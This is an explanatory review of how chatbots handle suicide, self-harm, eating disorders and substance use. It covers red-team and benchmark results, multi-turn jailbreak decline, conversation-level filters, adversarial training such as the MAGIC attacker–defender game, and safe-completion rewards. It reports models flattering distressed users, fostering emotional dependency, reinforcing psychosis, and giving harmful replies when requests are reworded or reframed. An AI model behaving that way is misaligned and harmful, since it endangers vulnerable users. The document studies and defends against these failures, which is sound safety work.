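Scale AI also had trained red teamers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. The most common was sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), which occurred in 15 conversations. The model encouraged emotional dependency in ten conversations and reinforced psychosis in ten. Few of these faults would appear on a list of forbidden content, and some become visible only with repetition. Although one warm reply does no harm, forty that present the chatbot as the user's main source of comfort may discourage the user from turning to other people.

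Xu and colleagues (2026) report that an adaptive automated test drew unsafe replies from GPT-5.1 in 71% to 74% of cases, depending on the scoring. A determined attacker can therefore still find weaknesses. This is compatible with Transluce's finding that newer models almost never endorse suicide when talking to a simulated user in crisis.

### Why models pass the older tests and fail these

The older tests' fixed scripts explain only part of the difference. DistressBench also uses fixed user messages, yet the median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of its conversations, and even the best model did so in only 40.4%. A test's scoring criteria seem to matter at least as much as how it produces its messages.

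A model can pass SimpleSafetyTests just by refusing, and it could also pass the nearly saturated scripts from 2025 with cold refusals that didn't direct the user to help. In DistressBench, the user often asks for nothing dangerous, so instead of refusing, the model has to work out what that person needs and include all of it in its reply.

In Transluce's writing tasks, the request itself may be harmless, while the information that makes it dangerous appears elsewhere in the conversation. Current models usually handle an explicit disclosure well on its own, but a test that sends only the disclosure, or only the request, can't measure whether the model connects the two. A test can detect this failure only if both appear in the same conversation and the judge reads all of it.

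Rein and colleagues also tested 22 of the 25 models to see whether they leave out help because they can't recognise a better reply. They paired a reply that had failed a criterion with one that met it, and asked the model that wrote the failed reply which was the better message to send. In another condition, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

The models could usually apply a criterion once they were shown it. Of the lost weight, 85% came from criteria for which a model identified the right reply but did not choose it as the better message. Only 4.1% came from criteria that a model could not apply even when it was shown them. In their explanations, models often defended the omission, and did so in 39.4% of cases of missing resources. This suggests that the models have learned a different standard for a good reply than the clinicians used, so more medical knowledge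 alone would probably not fix this.

The experiment has limits. Clinicians had written or revised the better replies used at first, and models may have disliked their style. When the researchers used another model's reply instead, models chose it 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%. Choosing between two finished replies also differs from writing one. When the researchers gave models their own account of what was missing, the new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. A developer who wants more complete replies will therefore probably need to train for them, and should first check that the clinicians' longer list serves people in crisis better.

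### Which failures depend on the definition

Some of these failures, most clearly the 35% from DistressBench, would not count as failures under the definitions that older tests used. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations behind that figure and recorded what help the model offered in each. Applying the shares they found to the full set gives these approximate failure rates among conversations in which the model recognised the crisis.

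| What counts as a failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one step towards help that clinicians specified | 35.3% |
| Final reply gave no route to human help | about 6% |
| No route that was adequate to the risk | about 3% |
| No route to human help anywhere in the conversation | about 2% |

The last figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, because it depends on only 11 of the 200 conversations. The 6% is higher partly because DistressBench scores only the final reply, and models sometimes gave a helpline earlier and did not repeat it. Someone who has already seen the helpline number may not need it again. Chatbots failed in a third of cases, but the study found that they left far fewer than a third of people without any help.

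The recognition figures are also sensitive to how clinicians score replies. Models met every criterion for identifying the crisis in about 68% of conversations, but they didn't necessarily overlook it in the rest. Clinicians agreed less on recognition than on any other area, because some thought a reply had to name the distress and others accepted one that showed understanding without naming it.

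The low scores for safety disclaimers are even weaker evidence. The instructions for drafting the rubrics required a criterion on disclaimers for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. Clinicians also agreed poorly on whether a reply met this criterion (kappa = 0.274). The median score of 8.3% shows that most models don't write such disclaimers, but it doesn't show that leaving them out endangers anyone.

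Failure rates on Transluce's exploratory behaviours depend partly on where the standard is set. There is no settled clinical standard for when a chatbot should stop helping with creative writing about suicide, and a stricter rule would produce a higher failure rate from the same conversations. But most clinicians would probably object if a model had good reason to think the writing was about the user's own death and kept helping without asking. An older test would have missed this failure because it never presented the situation, so a stricter standard is not the only reason it is now counted.

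Other failures are serious on almost any definition. These include the few remaining cases in which models helped a user prepare for death, the conversations that offered a person in crisis no route to human help, and the filter that left escalating distress without a reply. Harmful content is also a serious failure, and even the best model on DistressBench missed 3% of the weighted criteria for avoiding it. Some of that 3% may be the judges' mistakes, so clinicians would need to read the flagged replies to find out how many were dangerous.

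## Does the protection extend to other sensitive health topics?

Tests so far give little reason to think the protection extends to other sensitive health topics. Models that usually withhold harmful replies about suicide and self-harm give them much more often about eating disorders, and in most cases about substance use too. The size of this gap is uncertain. Researchers disagree less than one might expect with developers' critics and with each other's methods, but they have barely tested what causes the gap.

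### Sixteen conditions

In 2025, Schoene and Canca used two hand-written scripts to get self-harm information from several chatbots. In a 2026 follow-up, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, they and their colleagues tested six proprietary models on 16 conditions from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They used four kinds of attack and sorted the resulting harms into eight dimensions. Safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depressive disorder, failure rates reached 100% in some cases.

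Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes the study in more detail, though it gives the number of chatbots as eight and the paper's abstract gives six. The researchers held hundreds of conversations with the chatbots, which failed more often when the fictional user hid a harmful intention than when the user stated it openly. Claude refused most often across the conditions, and Grok performed as well as Claude's Sonnet model. The most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek that the team tested all failed 81% of the time.

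The university's article doesn't define a failure or give version numbers for those three models, so the 81% is hard to interpret. Three companies' models would be unlikely to have the same failure rate if each had been tested in hundreds of conversations, but a smaller number of tests per model would explain the match. If each model had one conversation for every combination of the sixteen conditions and four kinds of attack, it would have 64 conversations, and 52 failures would give 81%. That would make 384 conversations for six models or 512 for eight, which fits the article's "hundreds".

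If that guess is right, only 8 of each model's 64 conversations concerned suicide and self-harm. A model that passed all 8 and failed 52 overall would have failed 52 of the other 56, or 93%. A difference that large is not plausibly due to chance. But the results for any single condition would be weak evidence. At 95% confidence, four failures in four attempts are consistent with a true failure rate as low as 47%, and eight safe conversations on suicide and self-harm are consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%.

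Canca told the university that some models were more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which she considers much more dangerous. Small numbers might also explain this odd result.

### Eating disorders and substance use in the re-tests

Stamatis and colleagues made a second comparison, with many more replies and a single judge for all topics. They re-tested the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, including ten on suicide and self-harm, ten on eating disorders and ten on substance use. A later version of their paper adds models from DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot AI. The table shows the share of first replies that were harmful, then the share after the user gave a new purpose for the request.

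| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12%, then 13% | 18%, then 34% | 31%, then 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44%, then 54% | 58%, then 83% | 54%, then 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29%, then unclear | 54%, then 52% | 45%, then 43% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5%, then 29.6% | 35.1%, then 80% | 4.1%, then 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2%, then 10.5% | 40.1%, then 54% | 19.8%, then 35.9% |
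| Kimi K2 | 12.7%, then 58.1% | 38.1%, then 90.7% | 24.5%, then 78.3% |
| Ash | 0.4%, then 10% | 8.4%, then 18% | 9.9%, then 8.8% |

(The missing figure for GPT-5.2 is the one that conflicts with the paper's own statistics.)

All six general-purpose models did worse on eating disorders than on self-harm. On average, their first replies were harmful about 20% of the time for self-harm, 30% for substance use and 41% for eating disorders. Combining the topics hides this difference. For example, MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time, which is an average of its rates for the three topics (29%, 54% and 45%).

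A new purpose also raised rates more on the less protected topics. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed on self-harm, but their rates on eating disorders rose by 16 and 14 points. Kimi K2's rate on self-harm rose from 12.7% to 58.1%, so protection on that topic can be shallow too.

GPT-5 also offered to produce more material in 20% of its first replies about self-harm, compared with 65% of those about eating disorders and 60% of those about substance use. These offers may be harmless, but they suggest that the model more often treated requests about eating disorders and substance use as ordinary tasks. Its rates of harmful replies understate this difference.

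Ten prompts per topic is again a small sample. If the newer models are as consistent as GPT-4o was, 1,000 replies are equivalent to only about 13 independent tests, so the gap between GPT-5.1's 44% on self-harm and 58% on eating disorders could easily be due to chance. The agreement among six models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same prompts. The Center also did not match its prompts for severity across topics, so the ones on eating disorders may be closer to questions a model should answer.

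### Do policies and lawsuits explain the gap?

One explanation, suggested by Northeastern University, is that developers protect the topics for which the public and the courts hold them accountable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have clear policies on suicide and self-harm, but have not explicitly extended them to many of the other conditions in the study. OpenAI has also faced several lawsuits over suicide since August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Schoene argues that developers could protect users in the same way on substance use and eating disorders, and asks why they haven't. The companies did not answer the university's questions before it published.

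Models seem to be safest on the topics their developers have worked on hardest, and there is good evidence that developers have concentrated on suicide. Common Sense Media found in November 2025 that responses to suicidal ideation had improved significantly, but ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI still missed warning signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Ash shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Stamatis and colleagues, its training emphasises detecting and responding to suicide and self-injury risk, and its rate of harmful first replies was 0.4% on those topics but 8% to 10% on the other two topics.

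It is less clear that lawsuits directed this work. OpenAI had been training its models to withhold self-harm instructions since early 2023. It released GPT-5 in the same month as the first of these lawsuits, so most of that model's safety training must have come earlier. Yet GPT-5 did better on the self-harm prompts than the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If legal pressure were the main cause, the later models would probably have done better.

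Other results don't fit a simple division between suicide and everything else. DeepSeek V3 gave fewer harmful first replies about substance use than about self-harm. Transluce found that newer models reinforce delusions and mania much less often than older ones.

Policies are also difficult to separate from the concerns behind them. A company that considers suicide its gravest risk will probably both write a policy on it and train its models harder, in which case the policy doesn't cause the protection. A better test would follow a company that adds one condition, say eating disorders, to its policy, and compare the change there with the change on a topic it left alone:

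effect of the policy = (eating disorders after − before) − (other topic after − before)

Each term is a failure rate on a fixed set of requests. The subtraction removes improvements that affect all topics, such as greater overall capability. Researchers would still need to check that the company had not started work on eating disorders for some other reason.

### Harm that is harder to recognise

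The gap may exist partly because harm is harder to define for these conditions. At least one rule for suicide is fairly clear, which is to withhold information about means from a person in distress. With an eating disorder, an everyday tip may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. Axios reports that Mpathic's test of eating-disorder conversations included signals that looked like dieting, discipline or an interest in fitness. All the chatbots did worse on these conversations than on those about suicide, and missed subtle but critical clues.

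SimpleSafetyTests also includes requests about eating disorders, so the models' near-perfect scores on it support this explanation. The models can evidently refuse these requests when the wording makes the danger plain, and the gap appears only with the Center's less explicit prompts.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical experts to identify cues in users' language that lead to harmful responses, then tested models on increasingly dangerous requests about eating disorders. The models adapted uncritically to what the user asked, even as the danger grew. If they had complied only because the requests were unclear, they should have become more cautious. Clinicians can recognise these cues, so developers could presumably train models to respond to them.

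Schoene and colleagues call for clearly defined categories of harm for each condition, so the disagreement with developers is narrower than it first appears. If clinicians haven't yet settled those categories, a company can't simply copy its suicide safeguards to 14 other conditions. But it could help define the categories, as OpenAI did when it consulted mental-health experts on self-harm.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

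Far more people ask about food, sleep or alcohol for ordinary reasons than ask about means of self-harm, so refusing these questions turns away more people who are not at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 people who ask one kind of question are at risk, but only 1 of every 100 who ask another. In the first case, refusing everyone turns away about two people who are not at risk for each person who is. In the second, it turns away 99. A developer might therefore reasonably set different thresholds for refusal on different topics.

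Refusal can also fail people at risk. Someone who drinks heavily may need frank information to stay safe, and someone with an eating disorder may be asking how to recover.

This defence works only while the user's purpose is unclear. Northeastern University describes a case in which a model gave detailed information about drug use even though the request made clear that it concerned a minor. Novelists, nurses and curious adults would lose little if models refused such requests. A high failure rate on requests with a stated harmful intention therefore counts against a model much more than the same rate on ambiguous ones. The 81% figure combines both kinds of request, so it doesn't show how much of the problem a developer could fix without making the model refuse more legitimate requests.

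The studies also differ in what they count as failure. Schoene and colleagues used eight dimensions of harm, Stamatis and colleagues used a model to judge whether a reply was harmful, and Common Sense Media and Mpathic also looked for missed warning signs. A chatbot that politely answers a question about insomnia but overlooks signs of mania would fail a test for missed warning signs but might pass the one Stamatis and colleagues used. The true gap between topics could therefore be smaller or larger than the difference between figures from separate studies. The direction of the gap is more certain, because Schoene's team and Stamatis's team each found it within a single study.

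### When self-harm risk comes with another condition

Depression, eating disorders and substance use often accompany self-harm, and Schoene and colleagues report that major depressive disorder is among the conditions with the highest failure rates. A depressed person may be in danger long before mentioning suicide. If a model becomes careful only after suicide is mentioned, that person gets weaker protection early on, when a good response could help most.

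Safety filters can have the same gap. Ash's separate filter checks users' messages for signs of suicide and self-injury, and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. It would miss a user who writes only about an eating disorder, even if that user were also at risk of self-harm.

The weaker topics also add to a person's total exposure. If p1, p2 and p3 are the chances of a harmful reply on three topics, a person who asks one question on each, in separate conversations, has this chance of receiving at least one:

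1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3)

GPT-5's first-reply failure rates of 12%, 18% and 31% give someone who sends all three prompts about a 50% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. Someone who sends only the self-harm prompt has a 12% chance. The prompts were chosen to be risky, so these rates don't describe an ordinary user's chances. But they show that a low failure rate on self-harm can overstate how safe a model is for someone with several problems.

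Longer conversations may make the problem worse. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes Common Sense Media's finding that models often gave appropriate, scripted replies to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges, but that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones. A person with two or three connected conditions will usually need more messages to explain them.

A model might instead respond more cautiously on every topic after a user discloses self-harm. The comparisons above don't measure this, because each reports results for one condition at a time. Researchers could test it by sending the same request about an eating disorder with and without an earlier disclosure of self-harm. If the model gave the same harmful reply both times, its safeguards for self-harm would not be protecting a user who had disclosed it from harmful replies about eating disorders.

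## Why do safeguards give way, and how are failures used in training?

Models often refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another, or respond well to a disclosure but fail to account for it later. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which have some experimental support. Few of those experiments used self-harm content, so it is largely an inference that their results apply to suicidal users.

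### Helpfulness and safety can conflict

Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to avoid harm. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) calls these competing objectives. Training also penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. When a dangerous request looks like an ordinary task, this penalty works against safety training by making the model more likely to answer. The wording of the request affects which influence is stronger.

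Wei and colleagues proposed this hypothesis to explain why known attacks worked. It would also explain why models in Transluce's tests kept helping with creative writing after signs that the writing was about the user's own death. But one can describe almost any failure afterwards as helpfulness outweighing safety, so attacks alone are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Experiments that change the training and then measure both helpfulness and safety are more informative, and the results of two appear below.

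Human feedback may make the conflict worse. Saltz and Leibowicz note that reward models, which score replies during training, give agreeable replies higher scores when they are trained on people's ratings. Someone who writes that nothing will ever improve may like a reply that agrees, but a clinician would acknowledge the pain and gently question the thought.

### Safety training covers fewer situations

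A model learns language from far more text than its safety training uses, so it can understand kinds of requests that safety training never covered. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports supporting experiments, in which safeguards held against familiar kinds of attack but failed against less familiar ones.

OpenAI researchers sent the reasoning model o3 two requests for the same dangerous information (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). The model refused the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that sounded technical. Yuan and colleagues blame refusal training, which teaches a model when to refuse but teaches it little about what makes a reply unsafe.

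One pair of requests is only an illustration, but GPT-5 and its successors showed the same pattern in the self-harm re-tests, refusing the plainest requests and answering some less explicit ones. In simulated crises modelled on real cases, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages, when users expressed distress indirectly. Many failures therefore happen before a conversation reaches an obvious crisis. Early replies weren't necessarily more likely to be harmful, though, because the share also depends on how many replies each stage contained.

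Some indirect requests are ambiguous, and a model that answers them may be making a reasonable inference about who is asking. Limited coverage therefore can't explain every failure on indirect requests.

### Long conversations and earlier disclosures

There is good evidence that safeguards weaken under pressure over long conversations. The longest test so far comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), which gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety filter, Llama Guard 4, classified every reply.

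In the short version, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message and followed all the branches up to the model's sixth reply. In the long version, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that the filter judged safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
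| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies, so a test needs only a few turns to detect much of it. The thousands of conversations make each percentage precise, but they all start from the same two requests. The results therefore show that a steep decline can happen, but they are weak evidence of how common it is across requests or how large it would be in the companies' leading products.

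The cause of the decline is less clear. A language model processes earlier text through attention, a computation that divides a fixed total of weight among earlier tokens. A disclosure made two hundred messages ago shares that total with everything written since, so its share may be too small to affect the reply. Another possibility is that once the model has given part of an answer, that part becomes text it continues from, which makes more of the same likely. Or the model may become more likely to comply when a user keeps insisting.

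Salmani and Lewis found that the model's replies kept getting worse as the conversation went on, even though the simulated user's messages generally became less harmful, according to the filter. The latest message alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline, which fits the idea that concessions accumulate. But a message can look harmless and still pursue the original request, and the filter may have judged replies more harshly after reading a hostile conversation. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they did not isolate a cause. To do so, researchers could send the same request after fifty harmless exchanges, after fifty refusals, and after fifty exchanges in which the model had partly complied.

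Other studies suggest that pressure matters as well as length. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models held less firmly to their initial position when users of a health chatbot kept raising alternatives. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which simulated mental-health conversations, models overstepped safe limits sooner when the simulated user adapted to their replies. Safety can also decline in short conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

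None of these experiments tested whether later messages outweigh an earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which extra training on context improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the updated GPT-5 also stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations the company had selected as likely to cause failures. If these results hold up, models can learn to keep using what a person told them earlier, so the decline isn't inevitable.

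The cause is simpler when a person starts a new conversation, because the model doesn't have what they disclosed in earlier ones. ChatGPT now carries safety notes between conversations to address this. OpenAI reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm across conversations improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, but again gives no starting figure. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a note could affect how ChatGPT responds to that person in later conversations.

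### Filters that read one message at a time

A filter that checks each message separately will miss danger that appears only when the messages are read together. No experiment is needed to establish this, since it follows from what the filter reads. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define such conversations by three conditions:

- The conversation S as a whole breaks the safety policy: y(S) = 1.
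- Every turn t looks acceptable alone: the highest single-turn score g(t) stays below the filter's threshold τ.
- A score G that also takes the earlier turns into account reaches its own threshold θ.

Weak signs of risk can add up over a conversation. Suppose 15 in 10,000 users are at risk, and those users are three times as likely as others to make a certain kind of remark. One such remark raises the probability that a user is at risk from 0.15% to about 0.45%, far too low to act on. Five remarks, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, and raise the probability to about 27%. A filter that assesses each message separately never gets past 0.45%. Real remarks overlap as evidence, so five would raise the probability less than this, but still more than one would.

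It is unclear how often risk builds up this way in real conversations, and how well filters detect it when they do read the context. Mishra and colleagues compared filters on 972 three-message conversations, 750 of them harmful. They report the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, their own system scored 0.919, and a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, although it had been nearly perfect on artificial conversations.

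Reading the whole conversation is therefore not enough by itself. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) suggests this is partly because such filters rely mainly on surface features of the text and may miss implied harm. The high scores may also be inflated, because the harmful conversations came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so a filter could do well partly by telling the collections apart. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in an existing dataset, where a program could have scored perfectly just by counting user messages, because every harmful conversation had three and every harmless one had one.

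### Adversarial training step by step

Once testers have found failures, developers can use them to retrain the model.

1. Testers search for inputs that make the model reply unsafely and keep the ones that succeed.
2. People or a judge model label the unsafe replies, and clinicians or trained writers supply better ones. For self-harm, these should include the elements that clinicians look for and leave out information about means.
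3. The developer trains the model to make replies like the good examples more likely. The training data also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that resembles an attack.
4. Testers attack the retrained model with inputs that played no part in training. These should include new kinds of attack as well as new wordings, since a model can learn to recognise one kind and remain weak against the rest.

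The cycle then begins again with whatever failures remain. Researchers write its goal as a min-max objective:

min over θ of E[ max over a in A(x) of L(θ, a) ]

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, x is a harmful request drawn from a collection D, and E is the average over such requests. A(x) is the set of all inputs an attacker could use to pursue x, including whole conversations, and a is one of them. L is the loss, which is high when the model is likely to reply unsafely to a. The inner "max" selects the most damaging attack on each request, and the outer "min" sets the parameters so that these attacks do as little damage as possible.

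No one can compute the inner maximum exactly, because there are endless ways to phrase a request. Developers train against the worst attacks they have found, but a worse one may always exist. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove the model is safe, which is why the fourth step matters.

A model that refused everything would also achieve a very low loss. Developers can prevent this by adding a second term:

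λ × E[ H(θ, b) ]

In this term, b is a harmless request, H is high when the model refuses it or answers it badly, and λ sets the weight given to over-refusal. If λ is too low, the model refuses harmless requests from nurses and novelists. If it is too high, the model may answer more of the dangerous requests.

OpenAI followed a similar cycle for self-harm in 2025. Clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI reports that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met its standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The gains are substantial, but OpenAI chose the conversations and the standard, and it does not explain how much the test conversations differed from those used in training.

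### MAGIC, a game between two models

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as attackers find new ones. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an attacking model and a defending model together. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender replies to the rewritten version alone. The paper tests this method on general harmful requests, not on self-harm specifically.

The attacker first learns from examples of rewritten requests, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to play the part. Training then alternates. With the attacker frozen, the defender writes several replies to each attack and learns from the rewards they receive. Next, the defender stays frozen while the attacker improves in the same way. Each reply or attack has an advantage, which measures how it compares with others in its group:

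advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes those with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The two models' rewards are nearly opposite:

defender's reward = harm score + refusal score

attacker's reward = −(defender's reward) + format score

The harm score is positive for a safe reply and negative for an unsafe or controversial one. The refusal score is positive when the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The format score only keeps the attacker's output in the required form. Apart from the format score, whatever one model gains the other loses, so the game has the structure of the min-max objective above.

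Wen and colleagues prove that if every attack has a safe reply, the defender always replies safely once the game between attacker and defender reaches equilibrium. A refusal is usually such a reply. But training only approximates the equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the trained models, and the attacker still succeeds some of the time.

The table compares the effects of the method and of simpler kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Both harmful and harmless disguised requests use elaborate wording.

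| Training | Answered disguised harmful requests | Answered disguised harmless requests | Answered plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that never changes | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

All three methods cut harmful answers sharply. MAGIC cut them the least, but it had the advantage that the model kept answering harmless requests. Training on plain requests alone made the model refuse half of the harmless requests that were worded elaborately, which suggests that it had learned to treat unusual wording as a sign of danger. These results are some of the best evidence that helpfulness and safety conflict in training, and they show that developers can reduce the conflict with better training examples.

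The balance between safety and helpfulness was worse in a larger model. On Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC reduced the share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered from 58.3% to 7.6%, but refusals rose from 0% to 5.6% for disguised harmless requests and from 6.4% to 11.2% for plain harmless ones. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general usefulness fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. Wen and colleagues' claim that the method improves safety without compromising helpfulness is therefore too strong for this model.

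The safety gains may also be smaller than the main results suggest. Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards during training and then judged most of the tests, so the defender may have learned to write replies that this particular judge accepts. Wen and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge for some tests. On unmodified harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate before training was about 25% according to both judges. After training, it was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. Different test settings might explain part of this gap, but its appearance only after training suggests that the model had partly adapted to Qwen3Guard.

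Some of the protection carried over to attacks that MAGIC had not trained on. With GPT-4o as judge, five other automated methods succeeded on 44% to 75% of requests before training and 11% to 55% after. The protection carried over much less to attacks spread over several turns. With ten strategies per request, at least one succeeded on 94.9% of requests before training and 85.4% after. The share of individual attempts that succeeded fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. The training attacks were single messages, so this fits the idea that safety training protects best in situations close to its examples.

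MAGIC currently rewards any refusal of a harmful request, so a cold refusal to someone in crisis could score as well as a supportive one. A version for self-harm would also have to reward what the reply offers, such as a way to reach human help. Clinicians would need to check the judge regularly for the kind of drift seen with Qwen3Guard.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes what the reward measures. Refusal training asks whether a request is acceptable and teaches the model to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead score the reply. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response, which are a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

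r = h × s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for a reply that fully follows the policy. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, gives credit for doing what the user asked or for helping in another way, such as explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation. Suppose a full but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a careful partial answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the partial answer. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

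The method works only if the safety score is strict enough. An answer with one risky detail might have h = 1 and s = 0.7, which gives a reward of 0.7, higher than the careful answer's.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, to isolate the effect of the method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those two differ in many other ways. Outside raters judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

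| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

In the matched pair, which is the fairer comparison, the safe-completion model was much more helpful than its refusal-trained counterpart but only slightly safer. But unsafe replies also became less severe. Raters gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer replies from the safe-completion model than from its counterpart. On prompts about dangerous biology, a model judge rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A failure rate that counts every unsafe reply equally would not show this improvement.

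These results also support the idea that helpfulness and safety are competing objectives. If they conflict partly because refusal training allows only two responses, giving the model a third should ease the conflict, as it did here.

The categories Yuan and colleagues report are illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works for self-harm. OpenAI says its later work on suicide and self-harm builds on safe completions. The approach partly suits this topic, because it lets a model withhold dangerous details and still support the person. But the danger of a reply about self-harm depends heavily on who receives it, and the safety score can reflect this only if the judge sees any earlier disclosure along with the reply.

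The policy on illicit behaviour can't be applied unchanged to self-harm either. It requires the model to disengage politely when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, which would mean abandoning a person in crisis.

### What layers of filters can and cannot catch

No training method removes every failure, so companies also depend on filters. Suppose one filter misses 10% of dangerous replies and another misses 5%. The share that gets past both is:

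share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If one filter misses 10% of dangerous replies, a second misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of dangerous replies get through both. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the first filter also misses everything the second misses, so 5% get through and the first filter adds nothing.

The true figure probably lies between the two. Filters trained on similar examples are likely to have trouble with the same indirect wording, and if both read single messages, both will miss risk that builds up over a conversation. A developer can measure the overlap in what they miss by running both on the same set of dangerous replies. Adding a filter that reads the whole conversation is likely to reduce this overlap more than adding a second filter that reads one message at a time.

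Like judge models, filters raise false alarms that can outnumber correct flags when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 15 in 10,000. Suppose a filter has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people at risk, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

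- It correctly flags 0.95 × 15, or about 14 people.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 9,985, or about 100 people.
- Of roughly 114 flags, about 14 are right, which is one in eight.

Raising the filter's sensitivity to 99% would hardly help, because only about 13% of its flags would be correct. Cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 59%. Single messages are also harder to judge than users. OpenAI found indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in only about 0.05% of messages, so if the same filter were applied to messages, about one in 22 flags would be correct.

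Adding a second filter can make this problem worse. The pair from the earlier example would catch 99.5% of the people at risk if either filter could raise a flag and all their errors were independent. But if each filter wrongly flagged 1% of people who were not at risk, the pair would wrongly flag nearly 2% of them, and only one flag in 14 would be right.

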